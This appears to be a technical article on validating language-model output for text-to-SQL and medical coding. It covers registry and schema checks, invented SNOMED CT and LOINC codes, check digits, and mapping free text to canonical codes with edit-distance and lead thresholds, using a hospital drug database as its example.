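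Nested queries complicate the lookup because each has its own aliases. A `WITH` clause can also define a temporary table that isn't in the registry. *GROUND* leaves these tables out of its existence check so that it doesn't reject correct queries. *Post-SQLFix* (2026) describes a checker that builds a separate structure for each nested query. *EviLink* (2026) uses SQLGlot, a SQL parsing library, to trace columns through nested queries back to the physical tables.

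Some checkers avoid full parsing. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) finds aliases with a text pattern and compares each pair of alias and column with a list from Oracle's catalog. This takes less than a millisecond, but it skips aliases from nested queries and columns without an alias. In a test of 500 questions with GPT-4o-mini, the full system cut the share of queries that failed to run from 97.6% to 2.6%. However, it also gave the model the column names beforehand, and a hand-written list of columns produced almost as many correct answers (62.0%, against 62.6% for the full system). The checker in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026) is instead too strict, because it flags every query that contains a pattern such as `table.*`, which is ordinary SQL.

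### Why not wait for the database's error?

The database also resolves names, so a guard can usually catch a wrong table or column name by running the query and checking for an error. Some wrong names produce no error, however, and neither do unknown codes, for which the query returns zero patients.

SQLite, a small database that many text-to-SQL benchmarks use, provides the best-known case. Suppose that the model writes `drug_id` instead of `drug_code` and puts the name in double quotes:

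```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM administrations
WHERE ward_code = 'W12'
  AND "drug_id" = 'D202';
```

In standard SQL, double quotes mark a name and single quotes mark text. But when SQLite finds no column called `drug_id`, it treats the double-quoted name as text. It then compares the text "drug_id" with the text "D202" for every row, never finds a match, and returns zero. A missing column can also make a count too high. If a query used `"confirmed_on" IS NOT NULL` to count only confirmed doses and no such column existed, the condition would be true for every row, and the count would include unconfirmed doses.

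SQLite's documentation calls this behaviour a "misfeature" that remains because many applications depend on it. A developer wrote in a source code comment, "I now sorely regret putting in this hack." Since 2019, developers have been able to switch the behaviour off.

Nested queries can hide a wrong name in most other databases too:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM administrations
WHERE ward_code IN (SELECT ward_code FROM drugs);
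```

The `drugs` table has no `ward_code`. SQL allows an inner query to use columns from the outer one, so the database takes `ward_code` from `administrations` and compares each ward with itself. As long as `drugs` has any rows, the condition holds for every dose with a recorded ward. Shen and colleagues found a generated query in which an unknown column disabled a filter in this way.

A guard that copies SQL's own rules will also accept this query, so the guard needs a stricter rule. It can flag any column in an inner query that is written without a table alias and exists only in an outer table. If the outer column is intended, the model can write it with the outer table's alias.

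### Codes that models write from memory

A model may have seen a public vocabulary's codes during training and try to write them from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) measured how often this fails by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 assign SNOMED CT codes to the clinical terms in hospital discharge summaries. The researchers marked the terms in some runs and had the models find them in others. They counted a code as invented if it did not appear in the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT.

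The study's headline figure of 20–55% invented codes is a share of the *distinct* codes. Of all the codes the models wrote, 10.9–19.3% were invented, and a guard that looked up every code would have rejected that share. The two figures differ because each real code tends to recur, while most invented ones appear only a few times. For example, if a model writes the right code for hypertension 90 times and ten invented codes once each, the invented codes make up 10% of its output but ten of its 11 distinct codes.

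All three models invented slightly more codes when the researchers marked the terms than when the models chose and quoted terms themselves, perhaps because the models could no longer skip the hard ones. Short abbreviations from blood tests caused the most trouble. For these, the Claude models tended to make up numbers that resembled SNOMED CT codes or to use outdated codes. GPT-5.2 was more likely to give a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements. For MCV, the average volume of red blood cells, it sometimes gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code, and sometimes 33728-7, the LOINC code for tumour size. A guard can therefore check whether a code exists only if it has been told which vocabulary the field uses.

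In another set of runs, the model only picked out the terms. A search program found the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose among them. This nearly eliminated invented codes, but accuracy fell:

| | Invented, of all codes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from memory, terms quoted by the model | 10.9–17.8% | 68–72% | 32–55% |
| Choice among five retrieved codes | at most 0.003% | 16–20% | 23–25% |

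Precision is the share of the model's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the expected answers that it found. Another score, which gives rare concepts the same weight as common ones, rose from 5–9% to 12–15% with retrieval. The researchers tried only one search method, always with five candidates, so a better search might avoid much of the loss.

The accuracy figures also depend on an answer key that came largely from the coding software of Emtelligent, the researchers' own company. The counts of invented codes don't have this problem, because anyone can look up whether a code is in the release.

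Even when given five candidates, Opus and Sonnet each wrote one code that did not exist. A guard can catch this by checking that the answer is one of the candidates.

### Check digits

Nearly all the invented codes failed on format alone. A SNOMED CT code ends in a *check digit*, which a formula calculates from the digits before it. LOINC codes have one too, and their formula is easier to follow. For 787-2, the calculation starts with the digits before the hyphen and counts positions from the right:

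```text
digits in odd positions:    7 and 7, read as 77
double that number:         77 × 2 = 154
digit in the even position: 8
put it in front:            8154
add the digits:             8 + 1 + 5 + 4 = 18
subtract from the next ten: 20 - 18 = 2
```

Whatever the earlier digits are, exactly one of the ten possible final digits is correct, so a model that picks the final digit without calculating it will be right about one time in ten.

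SNOMED CT uses the Verhoeff formula, which passes each digit through two lookup tables. According to SNOMED International's *Check digit computation*, it catches every error in a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits, but misses about 10% of errors that add or drop a digit. The first two guarantees apply to small errors in copying a real code. A number that a model makes up entirely also has about a one in ten chance of passing.

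In Born and colleagues' tables, 96–99% of the distinct invented codes were malformed, almost always because the check digit was wrong. Their conclusion puts the share at about a third, which doesn't fit the tables. If the final digits had been random, about 90% would have been malformed. The share in the tables may be higher because some made-up codes that passed the check-digit formula happened to match real concepts, so the researchers counted them as existing codes.

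A SNOMED CT code with a correct check digit can also identify the wrong kind of thing. The two digits before the check digit show whether the code identifies a concept, a description or a relationship between concepts. SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* includes 100022, which is well formed but can only identify a relationship, so it can't identify a drug.

The check-digit formula can also reject real codes. LOINC lists 14 codes with wrong check digits, such as 5895-7, for which the formula gives 8. A guard with the full registry should rely on the lookup and ignore the check digit. The formula is mainly useful when the guard has no complete list.

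### When the registry is wrong

A registry can be out of date. Mishra and colleagues call their column list live, but their program reads it from Oracle only at start-up. If an administrator adds a column, the guard may reject correct queries that use it until the program restarts. If an administrator deletes one, the guard will accept queries that then fail. A guard can avoid most of these false rejections by reloading the list and rechecking before it rejects a query, but this won't catch the false acceptances.

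A registry may lack some entries from the start. The Oracle view that Mishra and colleagues use shows only tables that the connected account owns, not those that other accounts have shared with it. *EviLink* reports that the supplied catalog lacked three columns that correct benchmark queries used and had an empty entry for one table. A strict guard using that catalog would have rejected correct queries.

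The same thing can happen with codes. HL7 explains that no single distribution of SNOMED CT contains every code, because countries add their own to the international edition. Born and colleagues' models sometimes wrote codes added by Britain's National Health Service and the American health company Kaiser Permanente. A guard with only the American release could treat a real British code as invented. The registry should record the edition and release date of each vocabulary, as OpenHIE does for its list of admission types, so that such cases can be traced.

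Retired codes are harder to handle because a vocabulary usually keeps them and marks them as inactive, so a simple existence test accepts them. In Born and colleagues' runs without retrieval, about 4% of the distinct codes were inactive.

Rejecting every retired code would also be wrong. Suppose the hospital replaced D202 with a new code, D210, in June 2026. A query for prednisolone doses since March then needs both codes, because D202 covers only the doses before the change and D210 only those after it. The registry needs to record when each code was in use and what replaced it.

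HL7's operation accepts a date, so a program can check whether a code was valid when the patient received treatment. Mismatched versions are still a problem. In FHIR Chat's *validate-code and versions* (2019), developers listed several cases, including a code that a later version had retired and replaced, and one developer doubted there was a formally agreed answer. HL7's draft of the next version of its standard lets a program force a particular version of the codes, but HL7 warns that the resulting list of codes may be "both wrong and unsafe".

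The registry can also change between the check and the query. If somebody deletes a column, the query will probably fail with an error, but if somebody gives an old code a new meaning, the query will run and return the wrong patients. When the registry and the data are in the same database, the guard can check and run the query within one transaction that uses a fixed snapshot of both. Otherwise it can save the registry's version number with the result of the check and repeat the check if the number has changed. After a command that changes something, the system can also check that the change took effect. Yang and colleagues' system does this for each new setting before it runs the workload.

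## Turning free text into canonical codes

People usually type a drug's name, an abbreviation or a misspelling rather than its code, such as D202 for prednisolone. If the model copies their wording into the record, the guard has to work out the code. *Normalisation* maps a free-text value to its canonical code or, for a quantity or a date, to a standard form. It needs more care than a lookup because a mistake produces a real code for the wrong thing, which the registry check then accepts.

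### The cascade

Most systems try several methods in turn, starting with the most reliable, and stop at the first that succeeds. For the hospital's guard, the whole cascade could run like this:

The normaliser considers only the registry entries that the field accepts, and tries each method below only if the previous ones found no match. It first looks for a code or name that matches the text exactly, then compares again ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. Next, it checks an alias table of known synonyms and abbreviations. It then tries converting a quantity into the registry's unit, or a date phrase into a calendar date. After that, it uses edit distance to find the entry with the most similar spelling, then embedding similarity to find the entry with the most similar meaning. If every method fails, it returns "no match".

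  If exactly one entry passes a step, return its code and stop.
  If several pass, return "ambiguous" with all of them and stop.
```

The last line stops a looser method from choosing between two entries that a stricter one could not separate. Each step also brings its own kind of error:

| Step | What it resolves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | `D202`, `prednisolone` | The user means prednisolone but types "prednisone", which is also a drug |
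| Folding | `PREDNISOLONE` | Without punctuation, blood groups O+ and O- are the same, and 12.5 becomes 125 |
| Alias table | "acetaminophen" to D100 | "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis |
| Conversion | "0.04 g" to 40 mg | The guard assumes the wrong unit or year |
| Edit distance | "paracetmol" to D100 | Another drug has a similar name |
| Embedding similarity | "heart medicine ward" to W12 | The nearest entry is related but different, or even the opposite |
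| No match | nothing | A reasonable request goes unanswered |

### Folding and aliases

Capitalization matters because many databases treat "East" and "east" as different text. In *An Agentic System for Schema Aware NL2SQL Generation*, Onyango and Mansoor (2026) describe, for example, a query that filters on "East Bohemia" when the database stores "east Bohemia". Their system compares the values in each query with notes on the stored values and replaces any mismatch before the query runs. They didn't measure this step separately, so it's unclear how much it contributed to the system's 47.8% accuracy on the BIRD benchmark.

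The replacement is fairly safe because the guard uses the folded text only to find an entry, then writes that entry exactly as the database stores it. The danger is that two entries may fold to the same text, as O+ and O- do. A developer can find such pairs in advance by folding every name in the registry and looking for duplicates.

*LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a system that uses only these early steps. It fills in a 134-item form about patients with shortness of breath. A model first summarises the doctor's notes under nine headings, and fixed code then matches each item in the summary to an item on the form. The code tries an exact match, then ignores capitals and punctuation, then expands abbreviations with more than 70 rules ("hr" becomes "heart rate"), and finally checks a table of synonyms for all 134 items. It does not match items by similar spelling or meaning.

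Zabolotnii reports that more than 85% of the system's errors came from facts missing from the model's summary rather than from the matching. Using a model for the second stage too gave worse results, partly because it wrote "present" where the form required "y". However, the fixed tables miss any abbreviation that nobody has added. They also suit a form with 134 items better than a vocabulary with hundreds of thousands of concepts.

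Abbreviations are safer to map to codes when each field has its own alias table. In a list of vital signs, "hr" almost certainly means "heart rate", but in a dosing instruction it could mean "hour".

Public drug vocabularies offer similar lookups as a service. The National Library of Medicine's *findRxcuiByString* searches RxNorm, the standard American vocabulary of drug names, and lets the caller choose how strictly to match. The exact search ignores only capitalisation. The normalised search also ignores word order and punctuation, expands abbreviations such as "hctz" (hydrochlorothiazide), and drops the name of the salt, so that "morphine sulfate" matches "morphine".

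Dropping the salt is harmless for a question about who received morphine, but it matters for metoprolol, a heart drug, because patients usually take metoprolol tartrate twice a day and metoprolol succinate once. Even the exact search can return several concepts, since RxNorm combines names from many sources, so a guard that takes the first result without checking for others may choose a concept the user didn't intend.

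The stored data may need normalising too. *Semantic Layer Induction from Raw Telemetry via Hierarchical LLM and RAG Abstraction* (Jia and Anaissi, 2026) describes an online shop whose Android app, iPhone app and website record the same search under three different event names. The paper's system replaces random identifiers in the logs with an asterisk and merges entries that then look the same. Without this step, experts' average rating of the finished mappings fell from 82.3 to 66.0 out of 100. The same step could do harm in a hospital, where a program might treat the ward codes W12 and W14 as random identifiers and merge the two wards.

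### Units and dates

The guard must identify what a quantity measures before converting its units. To convert millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, it must multiply by about 18 for glucose but about 39 for cholesterol. So it should first find the code for the test, then use the conversion factor stored with that code.

A missing unit is more dangerous than an unusual one. "Glucose above 7" makes sense in Britain, where laboratories report glucose in mmol/L, and is equivalent to about 126 mg/dL in American units. If the guard reads the 7 as mg/dL, nearly every patient with a glucose result will match. A range check might catch this, but for many tests the plausible ranges in the two units overlap. A safer guard fills in a missing unit only if the registry gives a default for that field at that hospital.

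Relative dates depend on when the user asks. "Since March" means since 1 March 2026 if the question comes on either 5 December 2026 or 10 February 2027. On the February date, a rule that always uses the current year would produce 1 March 2027, which is in the future, so the query would find no patients. A better rule takes the most recent March that has already begun.

Some phrases have no single correct reading. On Saturday 5 December 2026, "last week" could mean Monday 23 to Sunday 29 November, or the seven days up to that day. "Last month" could mean November or the period since 5 November. The registry can assign one reading to each phrase, but the system should show the resulting dates next to the answer so the user can spot a misunderstanding.

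Models can make mistakes with calendar arithmetic or assume the wrong current date, so it's better if they don't write the final date. The model can return "since" and "March" as separate values and leave the calculation to code that has today's date and the hospital's time zone. *Synthetic Hospital* divided the work this way to create patient histories. A model placed each visit a number of months after the first, and a program checked the order and converted the months into calendar dates.

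### Edit distance and the misspelt drug

The *edit distance* between two words is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or replaces a letter. To compare words of different lengths, programs often convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

```text
similarity = 1 - distance / length of the longer word
```

Suppose that a user types "prednisolne", which has 11 letters. Both drugs are one change away:

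```text
prednisone    (10 letters)   delete the l    1 - 1/11 = 0.909
prednisolone  (12 letters)   insert an o     1 - 1/12 = 0.917
```

A guard that takes the best score will choose prednisolone. That may well be what the user meant, but the score is no real evidence for it. The candidates require the same number of changes, and prednisolone scores better only because its name is longer, so each change counts for less.

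A minimum score doesn't solve the problem. If the minimum is below 0.909, both drugs pass. If it is between the two scores, only prednisolone passes, again because of its length. If it is above 0.917, neither passes, but the guard also rejects every one-letter slip in names of up to 11 letters, the very errors this step should fix.

The useful information is in the gap between the scores, which is only 0.008. So the guard needs a second condition:

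```text
accept the best entry only if
  best score >= minimum score
  and best score - second-best score >= minimum lead
```

The minimum score keeps out text that resembles nothing in the registry, and the minimum lead keeps out text that resembles two entries about equally. The table shows four misspellings, each with a score of at least 0.9 for one of the drugs:

| Typed | Prednisone | Prednisolone | Lead | Result with a minimum lead of 0.10 |
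|---|---|---|---|---|
| prednisolne | 0.909 | 0.917 | 0.008 | ambiguous |
| prednisole | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.067 | ambiguous |
| predisone | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.150 | D201, prednisone |
| prednisoloone | 0.769 | 0.923 | 0.154 | D202, prednisolone |

The second row shows why the minimum lead can't be too small. Someone who types "prednisole" may have left "on" out of "prednisolone", but a minimum of 0.05 would let the guard choose prednisone.

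*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) proposes the same pair of conditions for AI agents that have to work out, for example, which "Alex" a user wants to email. It also recommends keeping all plausible candidates until this test, because the test can't detect a near tie if the search has already discarded the runner-up. Similarly, RxNorm's approximate search may return more or fewer results than the caller requested to avoid splitting a group of equally ranked ones, according to the National Library of Medicine's *getApproximateMatch*. An older version, described in the National Library of Medicine's *Approximate Matching in the RxNorm API* (2015), returned nothing when many terms shared the top score.

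The evidence that the lead is a better guide than the score is mixed. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measured how well each separates right first choices from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one deployed system, the lead reached 0.836 and the top score 0.764. In a test that matched phrases to database entries, there was no clear difference. Raw scores can also depend on the input's length. For one model in the study, the scale of the top score rose almost exactly in step with query length. A guard can use both measures, and a near tie between two drugs is a reason to stop even if the lead is no better than the score on average.

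Requiring a lead over the second-best match only works if the registry contains the right entry. Suppose the hospital lists prednisone but not prednisolone, because it doesn't stock the second drug. The misspelling "prednisolne" then scores 0.909 for prednisone with no other close match, and the guard accepts the wrong drug. Even the correctly spelled "prednisolone" scores 0.833. A developer can prevent this by adding the names of drugs that the hospital doesn't stock, marked as unavailable, so that the input can match them instead.

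ISMP (2023), an American organisation for medication safety, publishes a list of look-alike drug names with the US Food and Drug Administration, and recommends capitals that highlight the differences, as in "predniSONE" and "prednisoLONE". A guard could block the correction of any misspelling whose two closest matches are a pair on this list, whatever their scores.

### Matching by meaning

Edit distance doesn't help when two names for the same thing share few letters, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". An *embedding* model turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

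Embeddings are good at producing a shortlist of codes but less good at choosing from it. *H-DDx* (2025) tested several embedding models on free-text diagnoses, and the best ranked the correct code first for 71% of them, in the top five for 92%, and in the top 15 for 99%. BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text, ranked the correct code first for only 47%, so specialist training doesn't guarantee better results.

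Matching by embedding can confuse opposites, which often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) built a collection of Turkish synonyms from 15 million words and phrases. They report that raising the similarity threshold often failed to keep opposites apart, so they had to train a separate classifier to recognise them. In medicine, *Deep Neural Models for Medical Concept Normalization in User-Generated Texts* (2019) reported that models often confused hypertension (high blood pressure) with hypotension (low blood pressure). Comparing spellings doesn't separate this pair well either, since the two words have an edit similarity of 0.833.

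Negation causes a similar problem. A statement and its denial share most of their words, and *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) notes that texts with very similar embeddings are not always clinically equivalent. *NSIDDx* (2026), which describes a system for suggesting diagnoses, found 26 cases in which this kind of matching turned a symptom the patient had denied into one the patient had. "Denied: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became "Hemoptysis", and "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance, a rare genetic disease. The system then counted these as evidence for a diagnosis. A guard can avoid such errors by storing the negation in its own field and normalising only the symptom name.

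#### Choosing a threshold

Purja Pun, Basilakis and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping*, show that a fixed threshold guarantees little. They used code descriptions to translate disease codes between versions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), in 12 tasks covering four pairs of versions and three groups of diseases. Coverage is the share of codes that received at least one match.

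| Method | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every code with a similarity of at least 0.85 | 0.16–0.52 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.57–0.93 |
| The five most similar codes | 0.17–0.21 | 0.71–0.91 | 1.00 |
| A language model chooses from a shortlist | 0.47–0.71 | 0.53–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 |

In 11 of the 12 tasks, fewer than half of the matches with a similarity above 0.85 were correct. The second method's precision is low largely because it returns five matches for each code, and most codes have only one correct match. The language model did best, but it took almost 44 hours. That is far too slow for a live guard but acceptable for building an alias table, which people can review before anyone uses it.

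A developer should therefore set the threshold using labelled examples from the relevant field. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) checked a set of matches against physicians' annotations and plotted how many right and wrong matches each possible threshold would accept. It did this separately for side effects, conditions and accompanying conditions. It then chose the threshold that maximised the share of right matches accepted minus the share of wrong matches accepted.

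That formula treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. In a guard, a false match is usually worse, because it runs the wrong query without warning, whereas a missed match only means the user has to answer a question. So a guard should normally use a stricter cut-off than the formula gives.

### One phrase, two wards

"Cardiac ward" seems to be another input that needs a better score. The table compares it with the names of the hospital's two wards, using the same edit similarity as before. The second row drops the word "ward", since it applies to both. The third row also drops it, but compares "cardiac" with only the best-matching part of each name. This kind of partial matching is common, and *Beyond Exact Match* (2026) uses it to give "Fiji" a full score against "Fiji Natural Artesian Water".

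| Comparison | Cardiology (W12) | Cardiac Surgery (W14) |
|---|---|---|
| "cardiac ward" with the whole name | 0.417 | 0.600 |
| "cardiac" with the whole name | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| "cardiac" with the best-fitting part | 0.714 | 1.000 |

The top match depends on the matching method, and none of the scores reflect how the hospital's staff talk. Partial matching is the worst choice here because its result easily passes both of the earlier conditions, so every question about the cardiac ward would go to Cardiac Surgery.

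The misspelt drug had one correct spelling that the user was trying to type, but "cardiac ward" is spelled correctly and fits two wards, so no threshold can determine which one the user meant. If everyone at the hospital uses the phrase for Cardiology, an administrator can add it as an alias of W12. If usage varies, the administrator can make it an alias of both wards, so that the cascade returns "ambiguous" and the system asks the user.

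### How complete cascades perform

The *Synthetic Hospital* pipeline uses most of these steps. A model extracted 9,623 distinct diagnoses and 36,620 distinct clinical findings from medical exam questions. It also suggested SNOMED CT codes, but the pipeline discarded those and mapped the names itself in four passes, each handling only the names that earlier passes had not mapped.

| Pass | Method | Minimum score for diagnoses | Minimum score for findings |
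|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact match with a SNOMED CT name or synonym | – | – |
| 2 | Published map between ICD-10-CM and SNOMED CT codes | – | not used |
| 3 | Similar spelling | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Similar embedding | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The pipeline found a code for 88.0% of the diagnoses and 97.5% of the findings, but these figures don't show how many of the codes are correct. No pass requires the best match to outscore the second-best by a minimum margin. The thresholds in the last two passes aren't comparable, because spelling similarity and cosine similarity are measured on different scales.

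Even a threshold of 0.95 can accept a wrong match when names are long. "Type 1 diabetes mellitus without complications" and "Type 2 diabetes mellitus without complications" are different entries in ICD-10-CM, the American version of the classification. They differ in one of 46 characters, so their edit similarity is 0.978. A guard can prevent this kind of mismatch by requiring numbers to match exactly, however similar the rest of the text is.

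For ICD-10-CM codes, the pipeline instead accepted the model's own suggestion whenever the code existed and was specific enough for billing, which settled 83.2% of 53,746 mentions. Matching by name settled another 4.5%, nearly all of them by similar spelling, with a similarity threshold of only 0.70. A further 7.3% kept a suggested code that the pipeline had flagged as unconfirmed, and 5.0% got no code. The first rule never compares the code with the name of the diagnosis, so it would have accepted the code for type 1 diabetes next to the name "type 2 diabetes".

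Laboratory findings matched much less often, with only 28.9% of the 3,488 receiving a LOINC code, even though the program removed numbers, units and words such as "elevated" and "serum" from each name before matching. Most of the unmatched findings were conclusions, such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis", while LOINC has codes for measurements. These findings already had suitable SNOMED CT codes. The match rate was therefore low mostly because LOINC was the wrong vocabulary for them, and a looser threshold would have raised it by adding wrong codes.

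Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *MTDiag*, tried two simpler approaches before building a pipeline of this kind. They wanted to link every symptom in a collection of diagnostic conversations they were assembling to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which connects more than 200 medical vocabularies. They first asked MedGemma, a medical language model, for the identifiers, but it invented identifiers and terms. They then tried UMLS's own search service. Its exact search missed too many terms, and its fuzzy search ranked entries highly just for sharing words with the search term.

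They settled on two ordinary programs. One finds the medical terms in a text, and the other, QuickUMLS, matches each term by approximate spelling to an entry in a local copy of UMLS. The same text now always gives the same result, and every identifier returned exists in UMLS. Each match keeps its similarity score, so later users can set a stricter threshold. But QuickUMLS can still pick the wrong entry, as any spelling-based method can.

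Chouayfati and colleagues conclude that current language models are unsuitable for this task, but their experience supports the narrower claim that a model shouldn't write identifiers from memory. Purja Pun and colleagues' model chose from a shortlist of real codes and beat the purely numerical methods in most tasks. Born and colleagues' models almost stopped inventing codes when given candidates, although they often chose the wrong one.

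### Losing detail

A match can be correct and still lose part of what the user said. If someone asks about "prednisolone eye drops" and the registry has only D202 for prednisolone in any form, the query will also count patients who took tablets. A match can also be too narrow. If the guard maps "steroids" to D202 alone, the query will leave out patients who took prednisone instead.

Such losses are common. In *Mapping Medication Orders to RxNorm Concepts*, Staab and Karnopp found an RxNorm code for over 95% of drug orders, but only 75% of the matches identified a fully specified drug. Most of the others gave just the ingredient, which is enough to count patients who received a drug, but not to compare different doses, or tablets with injections. Anyone reporting a success rate for matching should therefore also report how specific the matches are.

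Broad terms may need several codes. In Purja Pun and colleagues' data, the older code for "mosquito-borne hemorrhagic fever" corresponds to two newer ones, for dengue hemorrhagic fever and chikungunya. This complicates the rule about the minimum lead, because two entries can have nearly the same score whether the user means one of them, as with the misspelt drug, or both, as with the fever.

For each alias, the registry can record whether it means exactly the same as the code, something narrower, or something broader. The guard can then apply exact aliases automatically, expand a broader alias like "steroids" into the full list of steroid codes, and treat a narrower one like "prednisolone eye drops" as a request that the registry can't fully express.

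Turning numbers into categories loses detail as well. Zabolotnii's program converts a heart rate of 105 into "tachycardic" (too fast) because the form requires a category. Nobody can later search those records for patients with a heart rate above 120. If the database has room for both, it should store the number and derive the category from it when needed.

### Values to leave as text

Some values have no canonical form, and normalising them does more harm than good. If a user wants all notes that contain the words "felt dizzy", the guard should search for exactly those words. Searching for the vertigo code instead would return different notes. Names of people, quotations and descriptions of pain also belong in text fields that the cascade skips. Chouayfati and colleagues link as much as they can to standard codes, but they keep the patient's history as text and allow a free description of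 each symptom.

Fields meant for numbers can also contain meaningful text. The emergency-department records in *MTDiag* include pain scores from 0 to 10, but some nurses had written "unable" or "critical" instead. The researchers reviewed these entries partly by hand and removed the visits they couldn't resolve, which were 1.4% of visits by patients who went home and 7.7% of visits by patients who were admitted. This suited their purpose because they wanted patients who could describe their symptoms. In a hospital's own statistics, the same rule would disproportionately remove the sickest patients, and replacing "unable" with 0 would record the patient as free of pain.

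Even when the guard does find a code, it should keep the user's wording next to it. The drug field for the misspelt request could look like this:

```json
{
  "text": "prednisolne",
  "code": null,
  "status": "ambiguous",
  "candidates": ["D201", "D202"]
}
```

The system can then show the user both drugs by name. If the guard had chosen D202 and discarded the text, nobody reading the record later could tell that the user had typed something else.

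## Correcting errors by rule

When a check fails, the guard itself can sometimes fix the output. A *rule-based correction* is a change that code makes by a fixed rule, without calling a model. It takes almost no time, and the same output always gets the same correction. But it can cause a *mis-repair*, which turns a correct output into a wrong one that often passes every later check.

### The parts of a rule

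Suppose the model writes this query for the hospital's database:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT a.patient_id)
FROM administrations a
JOIN drugs d ON d.drug_code = a.drug_code
WHERE a.ward_code = 'W12'
  AND a.drug_name = 'prednisolone'
  AND a.given_on >= '2026-03-01';
```

The query again takes `drug_name` from the wrong table, `administrations` instead of `drugs`. A correction rule for this error has five parts:

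1. The detector finds a column that doesn't exist in the table its alias stands for.
2. The uniqueness condition requires that only one correction is possible. Here, exactly one table in the query has a column called `drug_name`.
3. The change replaces `a.drug_name` with `d.drug_name` and leaves the rest of the query alone.
4. The fresh check runs all the guard's checks on the new query, in case the change introduced another fault.
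5. The log entry records what the rule changed and why:

```json
{
  "rule": "misplaced_column",
  "before": "a.drug_name",
  "after": "d.drug_name",
  "reason": "drugs is the only table in the query with this column",
  "recheck": "passed"
}
```

The uniqueness condition makes this correction fairly safe. The detector is just as reliable when a hospital record has no `from` date, but thousands of dates would make that record valid. If the guard fills in 1 January 2026, the record passes the fresh check, but the count includes patients from January and February whom the user didn't ask about.

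Even with the uniqueness condition, the guard can make a wrong correction if it checks only one explanation of the error. Suppose the model writes `w.name` instead of `w.ward_name` in a query that also joins a patients table with a `name` column. The rule for misplaced columns finds exactly one table with that column, so it changes `w.name` to `p.name`, and the query looks for a patient called "Cardiology". A rule for misspelt columns would have produced `w.ward_name`. The guard should therefore collect the corrections from every rule that could apply, and make a change only if they agree.

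Rechecking the query after a repair can't resolve such cases, because it shows only that the new query is valid. The check is still worth running, and *Post-SQLFix* applies a similar one to repairs that a model proposes.

### Filling in missing or doubtful values

*Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (Fang, Lü and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors that code can fix from those that require rereading the source. A quantum cascade laser consists of hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. The researchers had 12 models read 42 papers about these lasers and record the material, thickness and doping of each layer in JSON.

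One extraction system corrects errors in two tiers. Code fixes formatting errors, such as stray code fences, by itself. It also checks that each number is within a permitted range and that the lists of materials, thicknesses and doping levels are equally long. If a check fails, the code leaves the value unchanged and sends the field back to the model to extract again, with a note on the expected unit, range or length.

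In one example, a model wrote layer thicknesses of 3.8 and 13.0 nanometres as 0.38 and 1.3, probably because it confused nanometres with ångströms, which are ten times smaller. A rule could multiply suspiciously small values by ten, but some real layers are thinner than a nanometre, and the rule would corrupt their values.

However, the system's range check would miss this error. Its schema allows any thickness from 0 to 30 nanometres, so 0.38 and 1.3 both pass. The check would catch the opposite mistake, copying 38 and 130 ångströms as nanometres. Fang and colleagues tested only the system as a whole, so it's unclear how many errors the correction stage fixed.

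The schema also contains default values. A missing author defaults to `null`, which correctly records that the author is unknown. A missing document type defaults to "Journal Article", so code that applied this default would file a thesis as a journal article if the model left out the type.

A default can also decide the outcome of a later step. *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (Zhao, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that selects clinical trials for a combined analysis. A model extracts facts from each trial's record, such as whether the trial selected patients by a biomarker, and code uses them to keep or drop the trial. If the model's answer has the wrong format, the code uses simple text matching or a default value instead. A default of "No" could make the code drop a trial that belongs in the analysis. The system logs every value and every filtering decision, so a reviewer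 could find the mistake if the log shows which values were defaults.

Some defaults are harmless because the format defines them. In the hospital schema, `min_doses` is optional, and leaving it out means one dose is enough, so code that fills in 1 doesn't change the meaning of the request. The schema requires the `from` field because leaving it out has no defined meaning.

### Order and repetition

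The order of the rules can change the result. If the guard applies the rule for misspelt columns to the first query before the rule for misplaced ones, it looks in `administrations` for the name most similar to `drug_name` and finds `drug_code`, which differs in three of nine characters. If the similarity threshold is loose enough, the rule changes `a.drug_name` to `a.drug_code`, and the query then compares a name with codes and returns zero. If the guard first looks for an exact match in the query's other tables, it finds the right column.

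Some rules also depend on the results of others. A rule for integer division needs the types of both numbers, so the guard must first work out which columns they come from. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to repairs by a model, listing structural errors, such as a missing table, first because they can cause later errors. Without this ordering, the share of correct queries on the BIRD benchmark fell from 66.2% to 64.9%.

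Running all the rules a second time should change nothing, a property called *idempotence*. Suppose a rule converts a dose of 0.04 g to milligrams by multiplying by 1,000 but leaves the unit as g. The first run gives 40 and the second gives 40,000. If the rule also changes the unit to mg, the second run has nothing to convert.

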